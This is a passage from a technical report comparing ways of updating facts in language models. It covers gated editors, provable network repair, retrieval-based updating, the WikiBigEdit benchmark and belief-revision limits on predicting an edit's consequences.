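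This containment depends on the classifier, which Mitchell and colleagues also tested separately. In the harder set, it correctly classified 99.6% of easy out-of-scope questions and 96.7% of those resembling the edit. On a fact-checking task, it correctly classified only 70.6% of out-of-scope inputs resembling the edit. The researchers suspect that numbers are part of the problem, since a classifier may hardly distinguish a sentence about 105,000 deaths from one about 111,000. When the classifier wrongly sends a question to the second model, the answer is usually wrong, because that model got only 12.3% of the easy out-of-scope questions right and 4.2% of the hard ones.

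GRACE, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, uses distance instead of a trained classifier to decide whether an edit applies. For each edit, it saves a key, a radius, and a replacement output for a chosen layer. The key is the whole hidden state that enters the layer, not the MLP key that ROME uses. For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest saved key. If the distance is less than that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the saved one. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

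If a new edit is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing radius to cover it. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys so that they don't overlap. The developer chooses only the starting radius. A larger starting radius covers more paraphrases but also more unrelated inputs.

On a small T5 question-answering model, 1,000 edits needed only 137 keys. The model then scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and its score on its original task fell from 0.72 to 0.69. The Supreme Court classifier did much worse, with its accuracy on older documents falling from 99% to 81% after 381 edits. It can output only 11 topics, so a short list of possible answers evidently doesn't stop an edit from affecting other inputs. Perhaps the model represents many long legal documents in similar ways, so the radius around one includes others.

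Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, found the opposite weakness in GRACE, which rarely applied an edit to a paraphrase. Their own method copies the second MLP matrix W of one fairly late layer and trains only the copy, W′, on the edits. To choose between the two matrices, it computes

s(x) = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

where k is the layer's key for the input x. This is the amount by which the edited copy would change the layer's output. If s(x) exceeds a threshold ε, the model uses W′, and otherwise it uses W. Training pushes the score up for edited questions and down for a sample of irrelevant text. The threshold is the lowest score among the edits so far, which ensures that they all pass.

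After 1,000 ZsRE edits, one after another, to a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights, the scores were:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |
| WISE without the training that separates the scores | 84% | 79% | 72% |
| MEMIT, batch version | 69% | 65% | 62% |

Without the separation training, WISE answers more of the edited questions correctly but changes 28% of the unrelated answers. The training therefore helps contain edits but makes them somewhat less reliable. Individual edits are also harder to undo in WISE than in GRACE. A developer can switch off the whole side memory, but removing a single edit takes more than deleting an entry because many edits share one matrix.

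GRACE's results vary a lot between tests. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) reports that GRACE had almost no effect when used to apply 1,000 ZsRE edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Reliability was 28.51%, compared with 28.45% for the unedited model. Locality was 100%, but a gated method that never applies its edits would also score 100%, so a gated method's locality score means little without its generalisation score.

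Jung and colleagues' system, LightEdit, retrieves up to five stored facts for each query, and a classifier discards the irrelevant ones. If any facts remain, LightEdit gives them to the model with the question and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. If none remain, the unedited model answers. Locality on ZsRE was 99.66% with the classifier and 46.12% without it. The average score on four general language tests was 0.609 before editing, 0.611 after editing with LightEdit, and 0.233 after editing with AlphaEdit. In these tests, gating edits protected the model's general abilities much better than changing its weights did.

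### The arithmetic of gates

Even a very accurate gate can cause many errors if there are enough edits and enough queries. Suppose a developer stores n edits, each edit fires wrongly on a fraction p of unrelated queries, and users send N unrelated queries. The expected number of wrong firings is

n × p × N

If each of 500 edits misfires on 1 in 100,000 queries, a million queries would produce about 5,000 misfires (500 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000), compared with ten from a single edit.

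At most 5,000 queries are affected by a misfire, and fewer if several edits misfire on the same query. If the misfires are independent, the fraction of queries with at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 4,988 in a million. If all 500 edits misfired on the same queries, only ten would be affected. Real systems probably fall in between, since edits about similar subjects are likely to misfire on the same queries.

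| Stored edits | Wrong firings per million queries | Queries with a wrong firing, if independent | Misfire rate per edit that would keep the total at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 500 | 500 | 1 in 5 million |
| 500 | 5,000 | 4,988 | 1 in 50 million |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 48,771 | 1 in 500 million |

So keeping the same overall bound on misfires requires each edit's gate to become more accurate as edits accumulate. Nobody could verify a rate of 1 in 50 million for each edit separately, because that would take about 150 million test queries without a misfire. Testing the assembled system is much easier, since 300,000 queries without a misfire would support an overall rate of 1 in 100,000. The developer would have to repeat that test whenever the list of edits changed, which is one reason to keep edits infrequent.

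The assumed misfire rate is also optimistic. SERAC's classifier misjudged about 0.4% of easy out-of-scope questions, which is 400 times the assumed rate. WISE appears to do better, with a locality score of 1.00 even after 3,000 edits, but Wang and colleagues report only two decimal places, so nearly 5,000 answers in a million could have changed. The published scores are too coarse to show whether a gate meets the bound or misses it by a factor of several hundred.

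WISE's threshold might also loosen as edits accumulate, because it is the minimum score over all edits so far. One edit with a low score lowers the threshold for all of them and lets more unrelated queries through. The locality results on ZsRE show no sign of this, though ZsRE's unrelated questions are easy.

Editing is less risky within a bounded task because most of the million queries never reach the model. A gate that would misfire on a question about Lionel Messi does no harm when every query comes from the head-of-government form, because the form can't produce that question.

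### Repairs that come with a proof

Researchers have proved that a repair works for small networks. The method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) starts from a set of inputs and the outputs the network should give for them. It either finds a change to one layer that produces all of those outputs or proves that no such change exists for the paper's version of the network.

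Exact repair is difficult because a weight often has two roles. In a network of ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers and output zero otherwise, changing a weight alters the numbers that active nodes pass on and can also alter which nodes are active. The output can therefore respond to the change in complicated ways, and exact repair of even a single layer is NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two roles by using two copies of the network. The original copy determines which nodes are active, and the repair changes only the second copy, which supplies the numbers. For any fixed input, the output is then a linear function of the changes to one layer.

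They illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair should bring the outputs into the ranges −1 to −0.8 and −0.2 to 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three weights, the new outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The required range for the input 0.5 means a must lie between 0.6 and 1. The smallest total change that also satisfies the other requirement is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For a larger network, a standard linear-programming solver finds the smallest total change in the same way, with many more weights and requirements.

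The method can also cover infinitely many inputs if the network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function within each one. Checking the corners of those regions is then enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to make a digit classifier give the right answer for every degree of fog between a clear image and a foggy one. This is an exception to the premise that consequences need listing, because a proof can cover an infinite set.

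They compared the damage to other inputs with that from ordinary fine-tuning:

| Network | Weights | What they repaired | Accuracy lost elsewhere, provable repair | Accuracy lost elsewhere, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier | 727,626 | 752 photos | 5.3 points | 13.4 to 15.4 points |
| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines from clear to foggy images | 2.4 points (better of two layers) | 3.2 to 31.4 points |
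| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | 10 two-dimensional slices of a safety rule | 0 points | 11.9 points |

The proof covers only the requested outputs and the size of the weight change, which is the smallest possible for that layer. It doesn't cover the accuracy lost elsewhere, which Sotoudeh and Thakur could measure but not bound. A small change to the weights can still change many answers, as the photo classifier shows. In this report's terms, the method guarantees reliability but not containment. A developer could also require the answers to certain other inputs to stay the same, but if the list of inputs is finite, running the edited model on each one gives the same assurance about the result.

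This method would be hard to apply to large language models. GPT-J has about 8,000 times as many weights as the photo classifier. The solver needs a variable for each weight in the layer, so a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns would require 100 million variables. Even for the digit classifier, Sotoudeh and Thakur left out the first layer because it had too many variables.

Proofs about infinite sets also require piecewise-linear networks, whereas language models usually have smooth activation functions, as well as attention. At the size of the collision-avoidance network, the technique for finding the regions worked only in one or two dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur proved the safety rule on ten slices rather than across all five dimensions. The foggy versions of a digit lie along a line, but no obvious line or plane contains all the ways of asking who the prime minister is.

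### Objections

A gate only moves the scope problem into a classifier. SERAC's classifier has to determine which questions an edit affects, which is what makes editing difficult. It missed 14.5% of the hard in-scope questions, and Mitchell and colleagues found that it caused most of the system's errors on hard examples. Still, classifier errors are easier to deal with than side effects spread through the weights, because a developer can measure them separately, log each time the gate activates and retrain the classifier without changing the model. In some bounded tasks the gate needs no classifier, because the website's code already specifies which field to fill in.

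Trained gates also seem to work best close to their training data. Jung and colleagues tested RECIPE, an earlier retrieval-based editor, and found a locality of 97.52% on ZsRE, but 61.08% on CounterFact and 56.84% on questions from RippleEdits. They attribute the drop to training on a particular dataset. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single gate for all subjects, but it supports building one for a particular task.

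A more serious difficulty is that restricting a model to a narrow subject doesn't prevent an edit from contradicting its other answers. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID. GRACE would leave the answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged, although it should now be swine flu. Users also wander off the subject, particularly in conversation. It is probably best to restrict the interface rather than the topic. A form that can only query the latest pandemic can't expose the inconsistency, but it is much less useful than an assistant that can discuss pandemics.

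A related worry is that bounded editing is safe only where nobody needs it. If a developer can list every input and its correct output, a lookup table would do the job without a language model. Sinitsin and colleagues argue that tables fail when the wording or the camera angle changes, but this applies only where inputs vary too much to list, and there the premise about listing consequences starts to fail too. The case for bounded editing is strongest for tasks in between, where the inputs vary but the outputs are easy to check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Even for these tasks, the case is weaker than the original premises implied, because the developer can check each output as it appears but can't check all of them before release.

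Finally, many of the corrections people need aren't narrow. Wang and colleagues object to editors that need training on a particular domain because developers can't predict which domain the next edits will come from. Pinter and Elhadad add that choosing which facts to edit introduces its own bias, since popular subjects will get more attention. Supporters of bounded editing can accept both points because they don't claim that editing can keep a general assistant up to date. But this leaves them with nothing to offer a developer whose chat assistant still names Theresa May as prime minister. Pinter and Elhadad would not rely on editing even in narrow deployments, and would confine it mainly to research on how models work. For facts that change, they prefer systems that look up the answer in an outside store.

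## The case for keeping facts outside the weights

Pinter and Elhadad think a language model is a poor place to keep facts, so even a perfect editor with no side effects would be maintaining them in the wrong place. Their 2023 paper is an opinion piece without experiments, and they urge others to test its claims.

### Language models as fact stores

The idea of using a model as a store of facts goes back to LAMA, a 2019 test in which Petroni and colleagues turned 51,000 triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences. A leading model of the time got about 26.5% right, and Pinter and Elhadad cite later work showing that even this result depended on one-token answers and particular wordings. Models have improved so much since that the figure means little now. Pinter and Elhadad's more durable point is that a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in its training text, so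 models are unreliable on facts that people rarely write about.

They also think training has the wrong objective because it rewards plausible continuations. If most people wrote that Los Angeles is the capital of California (the capital is Sacramento), training would reward a model for repeating the error. Models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get contradictory answers. If an edit raised the probability of "Boris Johnson" to 95%, one answer in twenty would still be something else.

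For some questions, no replacement answer would help. If someone asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the question rather than name a different agency.

Editing also requires choosing among a very large number of facts. Wikidata held 107,323,022 items on 17 October 2023, and it isn't clear which changes deserve an edit. Pinter and Elhadad ask about a 0.3% change in a population statistic, an obscure sports record and the daily whereabouts of world leaders. Any choice will probably favour popular subjects. Someone also has to decide what goes into an outside store, but a developer can load a whole encyclopedia instead of picking facts one at a time.

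### Does the NP-hardness argument carry over?

Pinter and Elhadad's complexity argument comes from truth maintenance systems, which are programs that record each belief and the reasons for it. When a premise changes, the program has to work out which other beliefs still hold. Thirty true-or-false statements have over a billion possible combinations of truth values.

But NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case. A developer who would accept correct answers on 99% of the dependent facts needs less than that, and the hard cases may be rare. Updating the facts that depend on who is prime minister mostly takes simple lookups (birthplace, spouse, party). For some NP-hard problems, even a nearly optimal answer is hard to find, but showing that updating facts is one of them would take a separate proof, which Pinter and Elhadad don't give.

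They conclude that editing can achieve only approximate consistency and will most likely miss rarely seen facts. The first claim is reasonable if "consistency" means exact consistency in every case. The second may be true, but it is a prediction about how editors behave and doesn't follow from the complexity result.

The argument also applies to outside stores. Pinter and Elhadad say that editing a fact store is the same as updating a database, which is simpler than editing a model. A database makes it easy to change the entry for the prime minister, but someone still has to find the other entries that the change makes false. One solution is to store each fact only once and derive the facts that depend on it when a question arrives. The system then has to combine several stored facts to answer, which retrieval does badly.

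### What Pinter and Elhadad would allow

They accept editing for robustness checks and for interpretability probes, where a researcher changes a fact to learn how a model stores it. They also accept cautious editing of deployed models, but oppose any deployment that relies on editing as a critical component. A company could therefore experiment with an edited model, but it shouldn't sell a medical assistant whose drug information is correct only because of edits.

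They are more positive about concept erasure. In one common approach, a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict an attribute such as gender from one of the model's internal vectors, x. If the classifier relies on a direction w of length 1, the researcher replaces x with

x′ = x − (wᵀx)w

The new vector has no component along w, so that classifier can no longer tell the genders apart. The researcher then trains a new classifier on the changed vectors and, if it does better than chance, repeats the process.

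Pinter and Elhadad see two advantages in this approach besides its pre-declared scope, within which a researcher can measure success. First, the target is a general, well-identified concept, whereas "the facts" have no clear boundary. Second, the transformation is applied after the model has produced its vectors, so the model itself doesn't keep changing, which makes accountability easier.

Concept erasure can't replace editing, though, because it can remove information about gender but can't add a new fact, such as who the prime minister is. Erasure can also have side effects, since it removes anything else the model encodes along w. Pinter and Elhadad suggest that future research could extend erasure to some aspects of factuality, such as whether a statement is still current.

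### Retrieval and in-context editing

For changing facts, Pinter and Elhadad recommend retrieval: the system finds relevant text in an outside store and gives it to the model along with the question. The store could hold documents, a graph of facts or vectors, and the system can cite its source so that users can judge whether to trust it. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested a simple version:

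1. The developer stores each updated fact as a question and answer, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Boris Johnson".
2. An embedding model turns the stored question into a vector e that represents its meaning.
3. When a user asks something, the same embedding model turns the new question into a vector q.
4. The system finds the two stored questions with the highest cosine similarity, qᵀe / (‖q‖ ‖e‖).
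5. It puts those questions and their answers in front of the user's question, and the language model answers.

As with SERAC, the developer can undo a change by restoring the old entry. Other systems differ in the last two steps. The system in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) gives the model only the closest edit, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

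In-context editing also changes only the prompt, but it adds worked examples of how to treat the new fact. The standard method is IKE, by Zheng and colleagues (2023). According to *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), IKE selects three kinds of example. "Copy" examples encourage the model to repeat the new answer (reliability), "update" examples to give it when the wording changes (generalisation), and "retain" examples to leave unrelated answers alone (locality). According to the same paper, retrieval supplements what a model knows, whereas in-context editing tries to override it.

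### How supplied text can fail

A model may answer from its weights even when the right text is in its prompt. Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge this, citing a test of time-sensitive questions by Kasai and colleagues (2022) in which GPT-3 often used the retrieved text properly but also often gave outdated answers. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse when a passage contradicted its trained knowledge, even on tasks that called for using only the passage.

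This seems to be a problem especially for the facts that most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is less likely to change a model's answer about a fact that changes regularly than about one that never changes. A false claim about the location of the Louvre may therefore be more likely to change a model's answer than a true one about the new prime minister.

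Models usually follow a single clear statement. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the supplied text 94% to 100% of the time, and how sure they were of a fact made little difference. That test used one source and did nothing to elicit the model's own answer, so it is close to the best case for retrieval.

Retrieved passages can also contradict each other, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists separately from conflicts between text and weights. A search of a news archive could return one article naming May and another naming Johnson. The model may then combine them, or mix either one with what it learned in training, and Pinter and Elhadad note that it's hard to tell where each part of the answer came from. Researchers have looked for attention heads (parallel units within a layer) that favour either the supplied text or trained knowledge.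 But *Memory vs. Context?* cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so adjusting one head may not reliably make a model follow the text.

Finally, the search may return the wrong passage, which can be worse than returning nothing. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites tests by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases when a passage came before the question, whether or not the passage was relevant. An irrelevant passage can therefore cause side effects, much as a gate does when it fires on the wrong question.

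### The WikiBigEdit comparison

Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit to compare editing, retrieval and fine-tuning on real changes at a realistic scale. They extracted the facts added or changed between successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024, and used a language model to turn them into 506,035 question-answer pairs. Five models with 7 or 8 billion weights received the updates in eight batches.

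The benchmark also has rephrased questions, questions in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective, and questions about similar facts that should stay the same. Two-step questions require a model to combine two updates. For example, one update might be that podcasts are named after the iPod, and another that Apple makes the iPod. The question would then be who makes the product that podcasts are named after.

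Three editors that change weights directly (ROME, MEMIT and a revised version of ROME) broke down on Llama 2 within the first few hundred updates when the updates came one at a time. MEMIT remained stable when it received 10,000 updates in a single batch, but it was less accurate on them than the unedited model. WISE performed about as well as retrieval for fewer than 500 updates but had fallen back to the unedited model's level by 10,000.

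For continued fine-tuning, Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices. In a second version, they merged the result into the model after each batch:

w_merged = 0.75 w_base + 0.25 w_adapted

This keeps three quarters of the weight on the model from before the batch. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Method | Updated facts | Rephrased | In character | Two-step | Similar facts that should not change |
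|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4% | 43.3% | 37.7% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| Retrieval | 97.1% | 84.3% | 72.6% | 48.6% | 54.1% |
| Continued fine-tuning | 52.8% | 47.2% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuning with merging | 63.3% | 58.3% | 53.2% | 47.4% | 55.7% |

Retrieval's 97.1% is less impressive than it looks because the test questions are exactly the ones in the store. The result on rephrased questions is better evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Thede and colleagues report lower figures for retrieval, 78.64% on rephrased questions and 66.16% on questions in character, but both are still well ahead of the alternatives.

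Thede and colleagues count 82% of the questions as unsolved before any update, which is hard to reconcile with a starting accuracy of 45% unless the scoring gives partial credit. The last column measures how many answers are correct, not how many stayed the same. Retrieval raised that score by nine points, so it must have changed some answers that no update was supposed to affect. This helps users, but it would count as a side effect under a strict locality test. The retrieved examples may have raised the score just by showing the models what form of answer to give.

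Plain fine-tuning worked better than merging at first, but merging overtook it after about 100,000 updates. Retrieval also became less accurate on rephrased versions of older facts as the store grew, because there were more irrelevant entries that could be retrieved instead of the right one.

Retrieval's main weakness was two-step questions. The system found the first fact less than half the time, the second even less often, and both in only 10% of cases. This is understandable, since a question about who makes the product that podcasts are named after doesn't include the word "iPod". Even with both facts in the prompt, the models had trouble combining them. This simple system therefore does badly at the lookups that would keep a store of facts consistent.

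### A comparison from 2026

WikiBigEdit didn't test AlphaEdit, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared it with SCR, a retrieval system that adds selected facts to the prompt. They let each model write its answer freely and had another language model judge whether the meaning was right. This is harder than checking whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one. After a sequence of ZsRE edits to an 8-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, the scores were:

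| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.00% | 3.00% | 15.50% | 4.36% |
| ROME | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.00% | 35.00% | 8.00% | 7.62% |
| WISE | 2.00% | 2.00% | 7.50% | 2.52% |
| GRACE | 38.00% | 3.00% | 15.50% | 4.03% |
| SCR | 90.00% | 90.00% | 15.50% | 45.26% |

The unedited model scores only 15.50% on locality, so here too the measure seems to count correct answers. SCR kept that score exactly, while AlphaEdit lost about half of it. SCR also did far better on propagation, but got more than half of those questions wrong. Ren and colleagues found SCR best in nearly every setting when each edit described a whole event that changed several facts.

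AlphaEdit did better on an ordinary Llama 3.1 model, with 69.49% reliability and 55.50% generalisation. It also preserved mathematical reasoning well after 100 edits, but Ren and colleagues say it is sensitive to its settings. They think weight editing may still work under carefully constrained conditions. But for a developer choosing how to update thousands of facts, both comparisons favour retrieval by a wide margin.

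### Trust in shared models

Another argument for keeping facts outside the weights is that people can read them there. In *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone can download a public model, change it and publish the new version. Sharing platforms don't verify that the uploader has disclosed every change. An edit can be small and take little compute, and the edited model runs as fast as before, so a user may have no sign that someone has altered what it says on a particular subject.

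Most people use commercial models whose developers control the weights, which limits the danger. Youssef and colleagues argue that journalists and organisations with privacy concerns often prefer models they can run themselves, and that their readers and customers then rely on the output indirectly. They call for verifiable updates, better ways to detect and reverse edits, and voluntary labels where publishers declare their changes.

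This gives readable stores an advantage, but it doesn't make them safe. Someone who can alter the store or the prompt can change the answers, and Youssef and colleagues include in-context editing among the methods open to misuse. However, a developer can compare two versions of a text store line by line, while comparing two sets of weights shows that something changed but not which facts are different.

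### The editors' reply

Supporters of weight editing object that retrieval has its own drawbacks. Liu and colleagues list its dependence on search quality, limits on prompt length, added delay and a more complicated system. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) adds that methods storing edits in extra parameters or networks scale poorly when nobody removes old entries. That criticism targets systems such as GRACE and WISE, though the decline on older facts in WikiBigEdit suggests that text stores also need old entries removed. Some supporters of editing also think developers need control over the facts encoded in a model's weights, regardless of what the model can look up.

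Delay is the strongest of these objections. Ren and colleagues found that storing text made updates fast but answers slower, while weight edits took longer to make but did not slow answers. In WikiBigEdit, retrieval roughly doubled the processing time for a question. If that meant one extra second on a graphics card, the delay would add up to six minutes after 360 questions, which is the time Ikram and colleagues' editor needs for 3,000 edits. Over a million questions, retrieval would use about 278 extra hours. This comparison leaves out the time needed to retest the edited model, which could easily be longer than the editing time.

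The doubling is also partly due to WikiBigEdit's short questions. Its stored entries average about 14 tokens, so two of them can be longer than the question. In a 2,000-token conversation, two entries would lengthen the text by only about 1.4%, though the search would also take time. In-context editing adds more text because it uses examples. Youssef and colleagues list IKE as needing 33 of them to change one fact.

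A model used offline can still look up facts in a store on the same device, though it can't search the web. The embedding model in WikiBigEdit produces 768 numbers per entry, so vectors for all 506,035 entries would take up about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The store would be a burden on a phone, but a much smaller one than the model.

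Editing has a clearer advantage when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can publish a fact store alongside them, but can't make anyone install it or keep it up to date. A correction in the weights reaches everyone who downloads the new version.

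## Can the consequences of an edit be stated in advance?

A correction in the weights also affects every question those users ask, so before publishing, a developer would want a list of the answers that should change. Philosophers have worked for decades on a similar problem called belief revision, which is how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing is an instance of this problem and has the same difficulties.

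The classical theory of belief revision, AGM (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985), requires an agent to keep its beliefs consistent. A new fact is easy to add if it is unconnected to the agent's other beliefs. If it contradicts one of them, the agent has to give something up, preferably the belief that explains least, but philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing. AGM also treats belief as all or nothing. Bayesian theories, which Hase and colleagues take as their standard, instead give each belief a probability.

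*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) describes a further distinction, which Katsuno and Mendelzon drew in 1991. Revision means learning more about an unchanged world, while update means the world has changed. The prime minister edit could be either. If Johnson has replaced May, she becomes his predecessor, and she was still prime minister in 2018. If the model had been wrong all along, she may never have held the office. An editor that receives only "May → Johnson" can't distinguish the two cases.

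### What an edit request leaves out

The conclusions someone should draw from a new fact depend on their background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far has been black and only one object remains unseen, learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black, but the apple is very weak evidence if billions of objects remain.

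Two agents can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, a model that believes British prime ministers always lead their party should conclude from the edit that Johnson leads the Conservatives, but a model without that belief has no reason to. A tester would have to know what a model believed before the edit to judge its conclusions afterward. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had taken this into account.

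A new fact may also be compatible with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Ordinary edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister might live in any of several other places, and there would be little reason to prefer one.

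Editing datasets also usually leave out context, giving only a prompt and an answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". A person who heard this would want to know who said it and whether someone had moved the tower or built a copy. The source matters because a chatbot should accept a correction from its developer but perhaps not the same claim from a stranger. It also isn't clear whose belief the edit changes, because some researchers think language models have no beliefs of their own and only simulate the many people who wrote their training text.

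Finally, many consequences of an edit are only probable, and nobody has labelled their probabilities. Suppose a developer edits a model to state that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. The probability that it is venomous should change, but most people couldn't say by how much, and experts may disagree. If half the experts say 5% and half say 60%, the average is 32.5%, an estimate that none of them gave.

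Test designers can easily treat such a likelihood as a certainty. A sample rule in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) derives a husband's nationality from his wife's citizenship, so an edit to Valerie Hobson's citizenship is supposed to change her husband's nationality too. But many couples have different nationalities, so a model that left the husband's nationality unchanged could well be right and still fail the test.

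These problems are worst for invented facts. If the moon were made of cheese, nobody could say what the Apollo missions brought back. For a real change such as Johnson's appointment, only one set of consequences is true, and a developer can look up who leads the Conservatives now. Underdetermination is therefore less of an obstacle in practice than in the philosophical examples. Still, the developer has to know which answers to look up and make another edit for each one the model gets wrong.

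Hase and colleagues still call editing a necessary research direction, because models should be able to learn new facts and people should be able to control individual beliefs in those models. They contrast this position with Pinter and Elhadad's.

### A test with known right answers

Hase and colleagues got around the missing labels by building an artificial world in which they could calculate how each belief should change. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering ten relations, and paired the relations so that one in each pair affects the other. For instance, where someone studied affects their occupation, and their birthplace affects their citizenship.

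They then generated a corpus of 204 million tokens in a simple formal language. Each fact appears in ten sentences, at least six of which give the main answer, while the rest may give another. Other sentences use "and", "or" and "not", or call a statement true or false. A model with 83 million weights, trained from scratch on this corpus, memorised over 90% of the facts.

The standard for comparison is a Bayesian model that counts sentences. If n sentences out of N give a particular school for someone, and there are V possible schools, the probability of that school is (1 + n) / (V + N). For a fact that depends on another, the Bayesian model averages over the possibilities:

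p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

The sum runs over all schools. An edit is treated as enough new observations to make the new fact at least 95% probable. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that Arthur Green went to a certain architecture school. If 60% of that school's alumni are architects, compared with 2% of alumni of the other schools he might have attended, the probability that he is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 57%.

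Hase and colleagues edited the language model in 5,000 test cases by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP matrices, a method very similar to ROME. They then checked whether the model's answers matched the most probable answers of the updated Bayesian model.

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Edits that should change a dependent answer: before | Edits that should change a dependent answer: after |
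|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Another fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Another relation for another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

Every edit succeeded on its own prompt, and answers about other subjects barely changed. But when an edit should have changed an answer that depended on the edited fact, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that inference. It also still didn't treat the statement that she was educated there as true.

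Much of the drop from 93% to 76% may come from failed propagation rather than damage to other facts about the same subject. The scores after an edit use the updated Bayesian answers, so a model loses points for keeping an answer that should have changed. If about 18% of the cases called for a change, failures on those cases alone would account for the whole 17-point drop. In a separate set of edits that corrected facts the model had failed to learn in training, accuracy on other facts about the subject fell only from 100% to 97%.

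A score of 1% is close to the lowest possible, but it comes from one small model and one editing method. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Their model apparently never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. The corpus also states people's occupations outright, so the model could memorise them without learning that they depend on education.

The standard is also open to question. In this world, a person's occupation depends only on their school, so the ten sentences about Coates's own occupation count only towards the totals for schools. In the real world, someone who had read several times that she was a producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she went to a different university. Hase and colleagues know the right answers only because they chose which background beliefs to build in.

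*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports much better propagation in models trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations. Some of these models developed a bilinear structure, in which, roughly, each relation works like a fixed matrix linking subjects to objects. In those models, editing one fact also correctly changed the reversed fact and others that logically depended on it. Models without the structure failed to make these changes, so how a model organises its facts seems to matter as well as the editing method. These were all logical consequences, and merely probable ones may not propagate as well.

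### Earlier attempts to list consequences

In 2023, two groups tried to write down what should follow from an edit. For RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations and listed by hand which other relations depend on each. For example, if an edit changes a person's mother, it should also change their siblings, aunts and uncles.

On a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, ROME averaged between 49% and 61% across the benchmark's tests, depending on the group of edits. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" instead averaged between 81% and 83%. When ROME was used on GPT-J, the model got implied facts right 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% of the time for popular ones.

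When an edit fails to update an answer, a developer can't assume the model will still give the old one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA and found that the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In the rest, it gave no real answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant.

Listing the consequences of an edit is hard even for family relations. Under one of Cohen and colleagues' rules, siblings have the same mother, so giving the musician Prince a sibling from another family would also give him a new mother. Elsewhere in the paper, Prince's mother is the example of a fact that a new sibling should not change. Since half-siblings exist, either answer is possible. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 test questions by hand and judged that all of them made sense (none asked for the capital of a person, for example), but the judgment did not cover whether the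 expected answers followed from the edits. They admit that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

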